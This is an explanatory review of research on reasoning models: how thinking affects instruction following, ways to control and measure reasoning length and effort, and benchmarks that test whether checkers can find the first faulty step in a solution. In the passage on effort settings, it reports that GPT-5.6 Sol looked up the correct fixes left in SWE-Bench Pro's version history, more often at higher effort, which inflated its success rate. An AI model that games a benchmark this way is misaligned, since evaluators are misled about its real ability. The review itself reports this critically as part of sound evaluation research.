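Fu and colleagues support their claim partly by comparing reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they were built from. On IFEval, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct followed every instruction in 90.4% of prompts, but the version that DeepSeek trained on R1's traces did so in 78.7%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 81.0%, and s1-32B, a reasoning model built from it, scored 58.0%.

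They also trained four Qwen2.5 models. Some versions learned to imitate about 18,000 traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model. Others were trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, or with both methods in turn. The effect was clearest in Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Hard accuracy on MathIF | Average accuracy on five maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 16.0% | 13.6% |
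| Imitation | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| The same, with a small reward for using thinking tags | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Of the 16 trained versions of the four models, 15 scored lower on MathIF than the model they started from. For the two models that already specialised in mathematics, however, the drop was at most nine answers out of 420. Both started below 10%, so their compliance could not fall much, and differences that small could be due to chance.

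Trace length may explain the loss. Fu and colleagues found that answers after longer traces met fewer constraints. When they forced a small model to keep reasoning by adding the word "Wait" each time it was about to stop, its soft accuracy fell further. They also trained that model with different limits on output length. When the limit rose from about 1,000 tokens to about 8,000, hard accuracy on MathIF fell from 19.0% to 14.3%, while accuracy on the maths tests rose from 28.7% to 39.8%.

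They suggest that a long trace puts too much text between the instruction and the answer. To test this, they repeated the constraint at the end of the trace. Qwen3-32B's hard accuracy rose from 43.8% to 59.3%, while its accuracy on the problems fell from 70.0% to 63.8%.

### What else could explain the pattern

Across MathIF's 23 models, those that were better at math also tended to follow instructions better. The published scores give a correlation of about 0.77 between accuracy on the problems without constraints and hard accuracy. This doesn't refute the claim about what training does to a given model, since some developers may train harder for both abilities. But someone choosing among these models would not have to give up one ability to get the other.

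The training may also have been too narrow. A model can lose some of its ability to follow instructions when developers later train it only on hard problems, whether or not the new examples contain long reasoning. Fu and colleagues' reinforcement learning rewarded right answers and, in one variant, the use of thinking tags, but not compliance with other instructions. A useful control would be a model trained on the same problems with short solutions.

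Some failures may come from the test's settings. MathIF stops every output at 16,384 tokens, and a model that is still reasoning at that point hasn't written an answer. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) shows how badly this can distort a score. With thinking on and a limit of 256 tokens, Qwen3-8B used all its tokens on reasoning, and its accuracy on GSM8K was 8.4%. MathIF's limit is much higher, but long traces on AIME problems could still reach it. Truncation would make compliance fall with harder problems, longer traces and forced reasoning, which is the pattern Fu and colleagues observed. The share of outputs that hit the limit on each problem set would show how much of this pattern truncation explains.

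Repeating the constraint helped even though it makes the text longer, so truncation can't easily explain the improvement. This result is probably the best evidence that models lose track of instructions during long reasoning, although a reminder might also help a model that hadn't reasoned at all.

Fu and colleagues also found that adding constraints lowered most models' accuracy on the problems. For example, accuracy fell from 67.1% to 51.0% for a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of R1. Part of that drop could come from the program that finds the answer in the text. A program designed for the usual format might miss a correct answer written in capitals or wrapped in quotation marks. Verma scored the same set of Qwen3-8B outputs with three such programs and got accuracies from 54.6% to 90.4%.

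### Switching thinking on and off in the same model

Comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor mixes the effect of thinking before answering with the effect of the extra training. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, June 2026) separates the two by using models that can answer with or without a reasoning trace. It changes only the signal that turns thinking on, keeping the weights and task prompt the same. The paper tests five Qwen3 models and four of Tencent's Hunyuan models on IFEval, removing any trace before applying the strict score.

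| Model | All instructions followed, thinking off | Thinking on | Prompts whose result changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.5% | 59.0% | 20.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.0% | 70.6% | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.1% | 73.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.5% | 76.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.2% | 73.9% | 11.5% |
| Hunyuan-1.8B | 48.1% | 49.7% | 24.4% |
| Hunyuan-4B | 61.4% | 64.7% | 21.6% |
| Hunyuan-7B | 63.4% | 63.4% | 23.5% |
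| Hunyuan-A13B | 71.0% | 72.5% | 18.9% |

Thinking slightly lowered every Qwen3 score, but it raised three of the four Hunyuan scores and left the other unchanged. These small average differences come from many changes in both directions. For Qwen3-14B, thinking turned about 26 failures into passes and about 29 passes into failures. Some results would probably change after any small edit to a prompt, so the number of changes proves little, and it is more informative to look at which instructions had different results.

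Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 instruction types according to how thinking affected them in Qwen3:

- **Planning** has five types that mostly improved and require counting or coordination across the whole answer, such as reaching a word count or using a letter a certain number of times.
- **Precision** has nine types that consistently got worse and depend on exact form, such as avoiding commas, using only capitals or ending with an exact phrase.
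- **Neutral** has the other eleven, which showed no stable direction.

In Qwen3, thinking raised compliance by 5.3 percentage points for the Planning group and lowered it by 8.5 points for the Precision group. These figures can't confirm the grouping, because the Qwen3 results helped define it. Hunyuan is a fairer test, since Senthil Kumar fixed the groups before applying them to its results. With thinking, compliance in all four Hunyuan models rose by 10.6 to 20.1 points for Planning and fell by 5.3 to 9.6 points for Precision.

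Much of the Precision loss coincided with changes in answer length. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers whose lengths were within 20% of each other, the loss shrank from 8.5 points to 1.8. That comparison includes only 43% of the pairs and excludes those where thinking changed the length most, so 1.8 points is a rough estimate of the loss that remains when lengths are similar.

These results make a general trade-off between thinking and obedience hard to defend, because the overall effect depends on which instructions a benchmark contains. Seven of MathIF's 15 constraints match Precision types, two match Planning types and six match Neutral types, for which Qwen3's average change was +0.6 points. Applying Qwen3's averages to that mix gives a rough estimate of what thinking would do to compliance:

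(7 × −8.5 + 2 × 5.3 + 6 × 0.6) / 15 = −3.0 points

With seven Planning types and two Precision types instead, the same averages give a gain of 1.6 points.

This result doesn't refute Fu and colleagues' claim about training. A Qwen3 model with thinking switched off has still had all its reasoning training, so the switch can't show what the model lost through that training. For users, the result suggests only that it may be worth turning thinking off when an answer must have an exact form and leaving it on when the answer needs counting or planning.

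### Ways to control the length of the reasoning

ReasonIF states its word limit on reasoning in the prompt, but nothing enforces it. Software around the model can enforce a token budget exactly. *SubTokenTest* (2026) describes a method called budget forcing, in which a controller adds "Wait" when the model would stop too early and cuts off the reasoning when it exceeds the budget.

Gentler methods try to end the reasoning naturally near the budget. *BudgetThinker* (2025) uses special tokens to mark how much of the model's budget remains. *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025) steers the model as it writes, without a hard cutoff. On MATH-500, at least 75% of its traces stayed within each budget.

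Many developers offer effort settings such as low, medium and high, which don't guarantee a particular number of tokens. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) describes the different ways developers produce these settings. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to respond to an effort keyword in the system prompt. Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with penalties for exceeding a budget set for each problem. Thinking Machines Lab trained Inkling with a continuous effort value and a penalty for each token.

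A developer can also train a model to follow a numerical target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added the sentence "Think for N tokens" to 40,000 mathematics problems, with N drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. They then trained a small reasoning model by reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

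Missing the target length by 1,000 tokens lowers the score by 0.3 points, and a miss of about 3,300 tokens cancels out the points for a right answer. The model, called L1-Exact, therefore learns to use the requested length even when it could finish sooner.

That wastes tokens on easy problems, so Aggarwal and Welleck trained a second version, L1-Max, to treat the target as a ceiling:

reward = (1 if the answer is right, otherwise 0) × clip(α × (target length − actual length) + 0.5, 0, 1)

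The clip function keeps the second factor between 0 and 1. If α is again 0.0003, a right answer on target earns 0.5, one that is 1,000 tokens shorter earns 0.8, and one that is 1,000 tokens longer earns 0.2. A wrong answer earns 0 at any length. Naver used both rewards to train a larger model, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens, according to its *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025).

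MathIF tested both L1 models and DeepScaleR, the model they were trained from. Hard accuracy was 14.5% for DeepScaleR and 19.8% for each L1 model. The L1 models also solved more problems than DeepScaleR when the prompt included constraints. L1's training also rewarded correct answers, so reasoning training doesn't always make models worse at following instructions. Shorter traces could explain the gain, either because the models kept track of the constraints better or because fewer outputs reached MathIF's length limit.

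### Measuring deviation and overruns

If the user gives a target length, the relative deviation of one output is:

relative deviation = |actual length − target length| / target length

Suppose the target is 1,000 tokens and three traces have 900, 1,100 and 1,600 tokens. They deviate from the target by 10%, 10% and 60%, a mean of 27%. Two of the three are over the target, so the share of overruns is 67%.

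With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the share of overruns counts traces of 1,100 and 1,600 tokens the same, although a user with a little slack would mind only the longer trace. The mean deviation counts 900 and 1,100 tokens the same, which suits an exact target but not a ceiling. For a ceiling, it helps to add how far the overruns went and how much of the budget the other traces used. *BudgetThinker* reports how much of the budget was used, because a model can avoid overruns by stopping much too early.

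The absolute value in the formula stops outputs that are too long from cancelling out outputs that are too short. Aggarwal and Welleck's main measure allows this cancellation because it subtracts the target from the average length. By this measure, the error in the example is 20% instead of 27%, because the average length is 1,200 tokens. Two traces of 400 and 1,600 tokens would have an error of zero.

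L1's results show that a low mean error can hide large deviations in length. On mathematics, L1-Exact's mean error was only 3.0%, but its root-mean-square error, which uses squared deviations so that positive and negative ones can't cancel, was 18.4%. Further training cut the root-mean-square error to 10.0%, while the mean error rose to 3.2%. L1-Exact's control was weaker outside mathematics, with a mean error of 40.5% on general-knowledge questions.

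Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, deal with cancellation differently in a benchmark for the length of the answer. It combines 360 tasks with ten lengths from 16 to 8,192 words (characters in Chinese) and three kinds of instruction: equal to, at most and at least. For "equal to", with d as the relative deviation, the score is:

- 100 × e^(−5d) if the answer is too short
- 100 × e^(−2d) if it is too long

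An answer 20% too short therefore scores 37, while one 20% too long scores 67. Zhang and colleagues penalise short answers more because a user can delete extra text. That makes sense for an essay but not for a reasoning trace, where the user has already paid for the extra tokens.

The choice of measure can reverse a comparison. With thinking on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score for "equal to" rose from 55.4 to 61.3, but its mean deviation worsened from 30% to 33%. Scores also depend on the kind of instruction. For "equal to", most of the 26 models scored below 60, and the best, OpenAI's o3-mini, scored 75.4. For "at most", 19 models scored above 90, since any short answer passes.

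### Tests of budgets and effort settings

Verma tested whether a request in the prompt controls the length of the reasoning trace. Two Qwen3 models solved GSM8K problems with three length budgets, and Verma repeated the test with five random seeds.

| Model | Requested tokens | Average used | Difference | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 256 | 433 | +69% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 512 | 667 | +30% | 90.0% |
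| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 735 | −28% | 89.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 256 | 397 | +55% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 512 | 479 | −6% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,024 | 565 | −45% | 96.7% |

Qwen3-8B went over budget on 82.5% of problems when the budget was 256 tokens and on 15.7% when it was 1,024. Verma concludes that each model moved towards a length set by the problem, and recommends a hard limit for anyone who needs to stay within a budget.

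The requested length still had some effect, since quadrupling it made the traces 70% longer for Qwen3-8B and 42% longer for Qwen3-30B-A3B. The table also shows that testing one target isn't enough, because Qwen3-30B-A3B would appear to follow its budget almost perfectly if tested only at 512 tokens, even though its traces were fairly similar in length whatever the request.

Effort settings have no numerical target, so a tester can't calculate deviations or overruns. The tester can instead count the tokens used at each level and check whether the count rises. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), average reasoning tokens never fell as effort rose. But *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that the setting made almost no difference to trace length on arithmetic.

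Effort levels also aren't comparable between models. In the study of deictic ambiguity, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged at most 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial, at its "max" setting, while GPT-5.2 averaged up to 7,611, at "xhigh". When two models are compared at "high", one may therefore reason several times as much as the other. Effort can also affect other kinds of control. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that models comply less with instructions about their reasoning trace as effort rises.

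### Why accuracy belongs beside length

Accuracy at each token budget shows whether the reasoning was useful, which compliance with the budget does not. An empty trace stays within any budget or word limit, and budget forcing gives a deviation of zero by design. Accuracy can also show that a budget is too small to be worth using. According to the *Skywork-R1V3 Technical Report* (2025), the model scored 61.6% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, when it had 1,024 tokens, but 68.9% with thinking turned off. Its accuracy rose to 72.3% with about 4,000 tokens and 76.0% with about 16,000.

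Two methods that keep to the same token budget can also differ greatly in accuracy. With 512 or 1,024 tokens, the L1 models scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than their starting model did under budget forcing. Aggarwal and Welleck attribute this partly to the fact that budget forcing cuts reasoning off midway, while L1 learns to finish within the budget.

L1 could still make mistakes in a short trace that it avoided in a longer one. In one example, using 512 tokens, it had nearly reached the answer when it added 104,976 and 186,624 and got 391,600 instead of 291,600. It got the sum right when it used 3,600 tokens on the same problem. One example can't show that the extra length was responsible, but words associated with checking and correction were about twice as frequent in L1's long outputs as in its short ones.

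The questions have to be hard enough for the length of the reasoning to affect accuracy. In Verma's results, accuracy barely changed with the budget, probably because both models could solve most GSM8K problems with little reasoning. *CaveBench* (2026), a harder test in which models work out sequences of six physical events, shows clearer differences.

| Model | Effort | Average reasoning tokens | Sequences fully correct |
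|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Low | 472 | 59.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Medium | 1,218 | 67.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | High | 3,287 | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Low | 1,786 | 15.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Medium | 5,280 | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | High | 5,773 | 8.0% |

Higher settings increased token counts for both models, but for Gemini 3.8 Flash, going from medium to high lengthened the reasoning by 9% and reduced the number of correct sequences by more than half. In DeepSeek's own tests, reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the effect of more effort varied by task. On eight reasoning benchmarks, accuracy held steady or improved as effort increased, including a rise from 25.3% to 65.6% on a hard mathematics set. On coding tasks, more effort always produced longer outputs, but accuracy sometimes levelled off or dipped.

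An overall accuracy figure can hide tasks that a model solves only at lower effort. Sun and colleagues compared effort settings on eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol's effort from "high" to "xhigh" on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 tasks in a computer terminal, the model solved five tasks it had failed at "high" but failed eight it had solved. Chance may explain such reversals, since they ran each task only once per setting. In a separate test with four runs per task, they found reversals at about the rate that chance would produce.

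On tasks with many steps, testers also need to count more than reasoning tokens. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna could solve at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model calls with reasoning turned off and 5.4 at low effort. Each call reprocessed the growing history of the task, so turning reasoning off made these tasks 4.6 times as expensive.

Higher effort can also raise accuracy without improving the reasoning. SWE-Bench Pro tests how well models fix software, and its original version left the correct fixes in the projects' version history. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at "xhigh". When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at "xhigh" fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

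## Testing whether a model can find the faulty step

A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so judging its reasoning requires checking the steps. Experts are slow and expensive, so developers would like models to do the checking. A first-error benchmark tests whether they can. The model receives a problem and a solution divided into steps, and it must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none.

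Suppose the bakery from the earlier example bakes 12 trays of 8 rolls, sells 30 and packs the rest in bags of 6. A solution has three steps:

1. 12 × 8 = 96
2. 96 − 30 = 60
3. 60 / 6 = 10 bags

The right response is step 2. Step 3 has the wrong result, but it follows correctly from step 2.

Finding the faulty step tests how well a model checks reasoning, and a model that checks well may not solve problems equally well. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of olympiad mathematics, found that the best checkers were roughly the models that were best at solving such problems. But although GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the highest shares of correct steps, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worse than gpt-oss-120B at identifying the first error.

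Most of these benchmarks use solutions written for a reader, not the raw traces of reasoning models. These solutions are usually tidier than traces with false starts, so a model that is good at finding faulty steps in one may not be good at finding them in the other.

### How ProcessBench got its labels

The best-known benchmark of this kind is *ProcessBench*, from Alibaba's Qwen team (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It contains 3,400 solutions to problems from four existing sets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition problems), and OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH (mostly olympiad problems). Twelve open Qwen and Llama models generated the solutions. Within each set, half the solutions reached the right answer.

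Experts with doctoral-level knowledge of mathematics then looked for the earliest error in each solution. An error could be a wrong calculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept or the lack of a necessary justification. The experts hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve the problem themselves, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions but still told them to check every step.

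Three experts labelled each solution. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three gave the same label. Zheng and colleagues discarded a solution if no three of the five agreed, and they discarded about 30% overall. They also removed the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong answer but no error the experts could find.

The first three experts agreed on about 66% of the solutions kept in the benchmark, including 95.9% of the correct GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the faulty Omni-MATH ones. If the discarded solutions are counted too, they agreed on fewer than half. Requiring three matching labels makes the remaining labels more reliable but removes many cases in which the location of the error is debatable, so a checker would probably do worse on an unfiltered set.

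Experts also found a wrong step in 3.5% of the GSM8K solutions that reached the right answer, compared with 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. These solutions came from models of 2024 or earlier. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 24 of 154 physics solutions (16%) that reached the right answer, written by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The subject and the labelling rules differ, so the figures don't show whether models have improved.

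### The F1 score

ProcessBench computes two accuracies. On faulty solutions, it is the share for which the model names the labelled step exactly. On correct solutions, it is the share for which the model reports no error. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on faulty × accuracy on correct) / (accuracy on faulty + accuracy on correct)

A checker with 40% on faulty solutions and 90% on correct ones gets 2 × 0.4 × 0.9 / 1.3, or 55%, although the ordinary average is 65%. A model that always answers "no error" has accuracies of 0% and 100%, so its F1 is 0, while its ordinary average would be 50%. (Elsewhere, "F1" usually means the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is a different calculation.)

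Some models nearly always approve. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B had an average accuracy of 49.4% and an F1 of 2.5%, so one of the two accuracies being averaged must have been about 98% and the other about 1%.

Pandit and colleagues compare F1 scores with 50%, which they treat as the level of random guessing. That baseline is right for a yes-or-no judgement on each step but too high for identifying the faulty step. Suppose a checker flips a coin to decide whether a nine-step solution has an error, and picks a step at random if it decides there is one. It is right about 6% of the time on faulty solutions and 50% of the time on correct ones, which gives an F1 score of 10%.

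The harmonic mean still doesn't show which kind of mistake a checker makes more often, since accuracies of 55% and 55% give almost the same F1 as 40% and 90%. Someone who uses a checker to remove bad solutions from training data mainly wants it to catch errors. Someone who has an expert review every flag also needs it to avoid flagging correct solutions. Benchmark results should therefore include both accuracies.

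### Process reward models and prompted models

ProcessBench tests two kinds of checker. A process reward model is trained to score each step of a solution, and the first step that scores below a cut-off counts as its answer. A critic model is a general language model prompted to review the solution and identify the first wrong step.

Process reward models differ in where their training labels come from. For Math-Shepherd, a program cut solutions off after each step and had a language model finish them several times. The step's label depended on how many of these continuations reached the right answer. This method needs no human labels, but it measures how often a step leads to the right answer rather than whether the step is correct. A step with an arithmetic error can get a good label if the model later corrects the error and reaches the right answer. Zheng and colleagues trained their own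 process reward model on PRM800K, a set of mathematics solutions in which people rated each step.

| Checker | Kind | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Process reward model | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
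| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The process reward model trained on human labels did much better on the olympiad sets than the other two reward models. The reasoning models, QwQ-32B-Preview and o1-mini, did best overall, probably because they could work through each step before judging it.

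Some of the comparisons are uneven. Zheng and colleagues chose Skywork's cut-off to give the best F1 on GSM8K, which favours Skywork there and exaggerates its drop on harder problems. They also scored the open critics on a majority vote over eight attempts, but GPT-4o and o1-mini on one attempt each.

### Planting errors in correct solutions

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, avoided most of the expert labelling by starting from correct solutions and having GPT-4o put errors into them. Because the errors are planted, the benchmark can have similar numbers of each type. It contains 6,216 items with 83,456 step labels, in three groups:

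- **Simplicity** covers redundant steps and circular arguments.
- **Soundness** covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence.
- **Sensitivity** covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, along with correct alternative solutions that a checker should accept.

The first group doesn't quite test step correctness. Song and colleagues note that a redundant step leaves a solution correct, so a process reward model trained to reject only wrong steps is right to approve a redundant one. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, the best process reward model they tested, scored 73.7 on false statements and 50.4 on redundancy. The redundancy score may reflect the definition of an error more than the model's skill.

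The alternative solutions contain no errors, so a model that approves every step gets them right. Even MetaMath-7B, which scored 49.7 overall, got 98.0 on them. Including them raises every model's average for sensitivity.

PRMBench has models judge every step. Its PRMScore averages two standard F1 scores, one for identifying correct steps and one for identifying faulty ones. A checker that approves everything gets zero on ProcessBench's F1, but it would get about 46 on PRMScore if the two scores are weighted equally, because an average item has 13.4 steps, of which only 2.1 are faulty. Several of the tested models scored between 47 and 55. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o1-mini, both scored 68.8 (o1-mini on a sample of 394 items), compared with 83.8 for people.

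Song and colleagues also tested whether process reward models with higher PRMScores are better at choosing answers. They had seven models each pick the best of eight candidate solutions to mathematics problems. PRMScore had almost no rank correlation (−0.05) with the accuracy of the chosen answers. However, all seven accuracies lay between 72.7% and 75.1%, a range so narrow that any correlation would be hard to detect.

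### Late detection and a bias towards approval

*Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu et al., 2025) sorts planted errors by the kind of reasoning they affect. Its 2,995 solutions cover six kinds: restating the problem, breaking it into parts, gathering relevant facts, deducing, verifying and combining results. GPT-4o planted the errors, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected solutions whose error was implausible or of the wrong type.

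Most of the checkers were biased towards accepting steps as correct. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 90.8% of correct steps but rejected only 42.9% of faulty ones. The four general models whose accuracies Li and colleagues published had the same bias, though it was weaker. Skywork-PRM-7B had the opposite bias, accepting only 22.7% of correct steps and rejecting 93.0% of faulty ones.

Li and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and o3-mini tended to flag errors late. Approval bias alone could produce that result, even if the models were no worse at spotting early errors than later ones. The average item has three faulty steps. If a checker catches each one 43% of the time, independently of the others, its first flag will fall on the first faulty step in 43% of solutions, on the second in 24% and on the third in 14%, and it will miss all three in 19%.

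A similar problem affects the comparison between reasoning patterns. Nearly all the models were worse at finding errors in restating, breaking down and gathering, which Li and colleagues attribute to a shortage of such steps in training data. But the position of the errors could also explain the result, because errors in those patterns begin, on average, at steps 1.5, 3.0 and 3.1, compared with steps 5.4 to 7.2 for the other three. To separate the effects of pattern and position, a benchmark would need different kinds of error planted at the same step.

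### Natural against planted errors

Benchmark builders know where a planted error is, whereas experts have to label natural errors, and some types of natural error are rare. But planted errors can differ from the mistakes models actually make, as Pandit and colleagues object. The planting can also go wrong: when volunteers checked a tenth of PRMBench, they judged just over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable. If the rest is similar, up to about 500 items in the whole benchmark are flawed.

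The original solutions may also contain errors. Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, point out that the people who labelled PRM800K, from which PRMBench takes its correct solutions, only had to agree with reference labels a little over 75% of the time. They infer that up to a quarter of the labels could be wrong. That is a bound on what the selection rule allowed, not a measured error rate. (Their own alternative is to use planning puzzles, where a program can check every step.)

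Scores for the same process reward models show how much depends on the benchmark.

| Process reward model | ProcessBench (natural errors) | PRMBench (planted) | Socratic-PRMBench (planted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 65.1 | 43.6 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 31.5 | 47.0 | 64.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | 28.4 | 54.4 | 48.8 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | 26.6 | 54.2 | 51.5 |

ProcessBench scores are on a different scale from the other two benchmarks' scores, so only the rankings can be compared. Skywork ranks first on ProcessBench and PRMBench but last on Socratic-PRMBench, while Math-Shepherd ranks last on PRMBench and first on Socratic-PRMBench. The rankings on the two benchmarks with planted errors, PRMBench and Socratic-PRMBench, therefore differ from each other at least as much as either differs from the ranking on ProcessBench, where the errors are natural.

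The choice of cut-off may explain part of this. In one analysis, Song and colleagues give Skywork a PRMScore of 36.2 instead of 65.1, and the model approves only 30.1% of correct steps. A stricter cut-off would have that effect. Anyone who tests a process reward model should set the cut-off on separate data and publish it with the score.

### Other subjects and longer traces

BIG-Bench Mistake (2023) marks the first mistake in model-written solutions to tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. MR-Ben (2024) contains 5,975 human-labelled items from subjects including medicine, chemistry and programming. Pandit and colleagues consider MR-Ben's questions easy and the models that wrote its solutions weak, so it probably does little to distinguish between today's best checkers.

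Later datasets move further from mathematics. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) covers reasoning models that predict a program's output, and marks the statement where their reasoning first went wrong. It examines only traces that led to wrong predictions, so it leaves out faulty reasoning that reached a correct one. *ProJudge* (2025) covers several scientific disciplines and includes problems with images. In its data, mistakes in reading an image peaked around step 3, while reasoning errors became more frequent in later steps.

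DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025), is the main benchmark for the long traces of reasoning models. It has 1,236 traces, the longest over 13,000 tokens. Fewer than half are about mathematics, and the rest cover programming, natural science and general reasoning.

Benchmark builders can also plant errors in long traces. *ReasoningLens* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to discard traces that already contain errors and then insert errors into the rest. If GPT-5.4 misses an existing error, that error stays in the trace unlabeled, and a better checker is penalized for finding it.

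### Cutting a text into steps

A benchmark for finding the first wrong step depends on how solutions are divided into steps. Models often separate steps with a blank line, but some put one after every equation and others write a whole argument in a single paragraph. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each step was a complete piece of reasoning. The model altered the text in under 0.5% of solutions, which matters little because the experts labelled the new version.

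Yeadon and colleagues had the models number their steps as they wrote. This is simpler, but a model may reason differently when it has to produce a numbered list. DeltaBench divides each trace into sections and records the first wrong step in each section that contains an error. This suits a long trace better than one list of several hundred steps.

Dividing a solution into smaller steps makes the faulty one harder to find, even by guessing. A random guess is right a quarter of the time if the solution has four steps, and a twelfth of the time if the same text is divided into twelve. Scores from benchmarks that divide solutions differently are therefore hard to compare.

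One response is to accept a near miss. For *SearchAuditor* (2026), a system that diagnoses failures by search agents, human annotators marked a range of acceptable steps around the critical one. But a wider target is also easier to hit by accident. Yeadon and colleagues correct for this with:

skill = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

The checkers found the exact faulty step in 26.1% of faulty solutions. Also accepting the steps on either side raised this by 11.1 percentage points, but it raised the rate expected by chance by 13.6 points. After correcting for chance, skill was 0.199 for exact matches and 0.201 when adjacent steps counted, so the extra matches do not show that the checkers had nearly found the error.

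### Steps after the first error

In the bakery solution, step 3 divides 60 by 6 correctly, but 60 is the wrong number. Benchmarks treat such a step in at least three ways.

| Benchmark | Label for step 2 (96 − 30 = 60) | Label for step 3 (60 / 6 = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| ProcessBench | First error | None |
| Hard2Verify | Wrong | Wrong, because it builds on an error |
| AudioProcessBench | Wrong | Wrong, as a propagated error |

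Zheng and colleagues ask only for the first error because they consider the correctness of later steps ambiguous. Pandit and colleagues follow the practice of mathematics competitions, where a solution has to be right throughout. In *AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, a later step can still count as correct if it retracts the error or doesn't rely on it.

Labelling every step gives more information, but one early error can decide most of the score. If step 2 of a ten-step solution is wrong and every later step depends on it, nine steps are labelled wrong because of one mistake. A checker's mistake about an early step spreads in the same way. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) describes a tool for finding errors in traces, and 44% of the tool's false alarms were on steps that depended on an earlier statement it had wrongly rejected. Reporting the first-error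 score next to the per-step score shows how much these linked errors affect the result.

### Traces that correct themselves

Reasoning models often try an approach, notice a problem and start again. Yeadon and colleagues found that this caused more disagreement among their annotators than anything else. They decided to count a false statement as an error even if the model later corrects it, but not to penalize a model for trying a method and dropping it. For example, a model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then abandon it without penalty, but if it misapplies the principle, the solution fails at that step.

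This gives every solution a definite label, but it treats a corrected error the same as one that ruins the argument. Of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a faulty step, 8 had the error in an abandoned branch or corrected it before the end. Another 7 contained a false side remark, and 7 had a numerical or algebraic error that didn't affect the requested result. The argument for the answer failed in only 2. In one of these, the model had to say whether a resonance frequency rises or falls, but it argued about the amplitude instead and was right because both fall.

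When a model corrects an error in its trace, the steps that support its answer can still form a correct derivation, so the error is weak evidence about whether the model had good grounds for the answer. The error matters more to someone who reads the trace as it appears and may act on a false claim before the model corrects it. Benchmark builders can cover both cases by recording the first false statement, whether the model corrected it, and whether the answer depends on it. DeltaBench provides some of this information. It tags sections where the model changes strategy and sections where it reflects on its work, and notes whether the reflection is right.

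### How often experts agree

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that some of ProcessBench's labelled error locations may be wrong, especially for olympiad problems. An outside team could estimate how many are wrong by relabelling a random sample without seeing the original labels.

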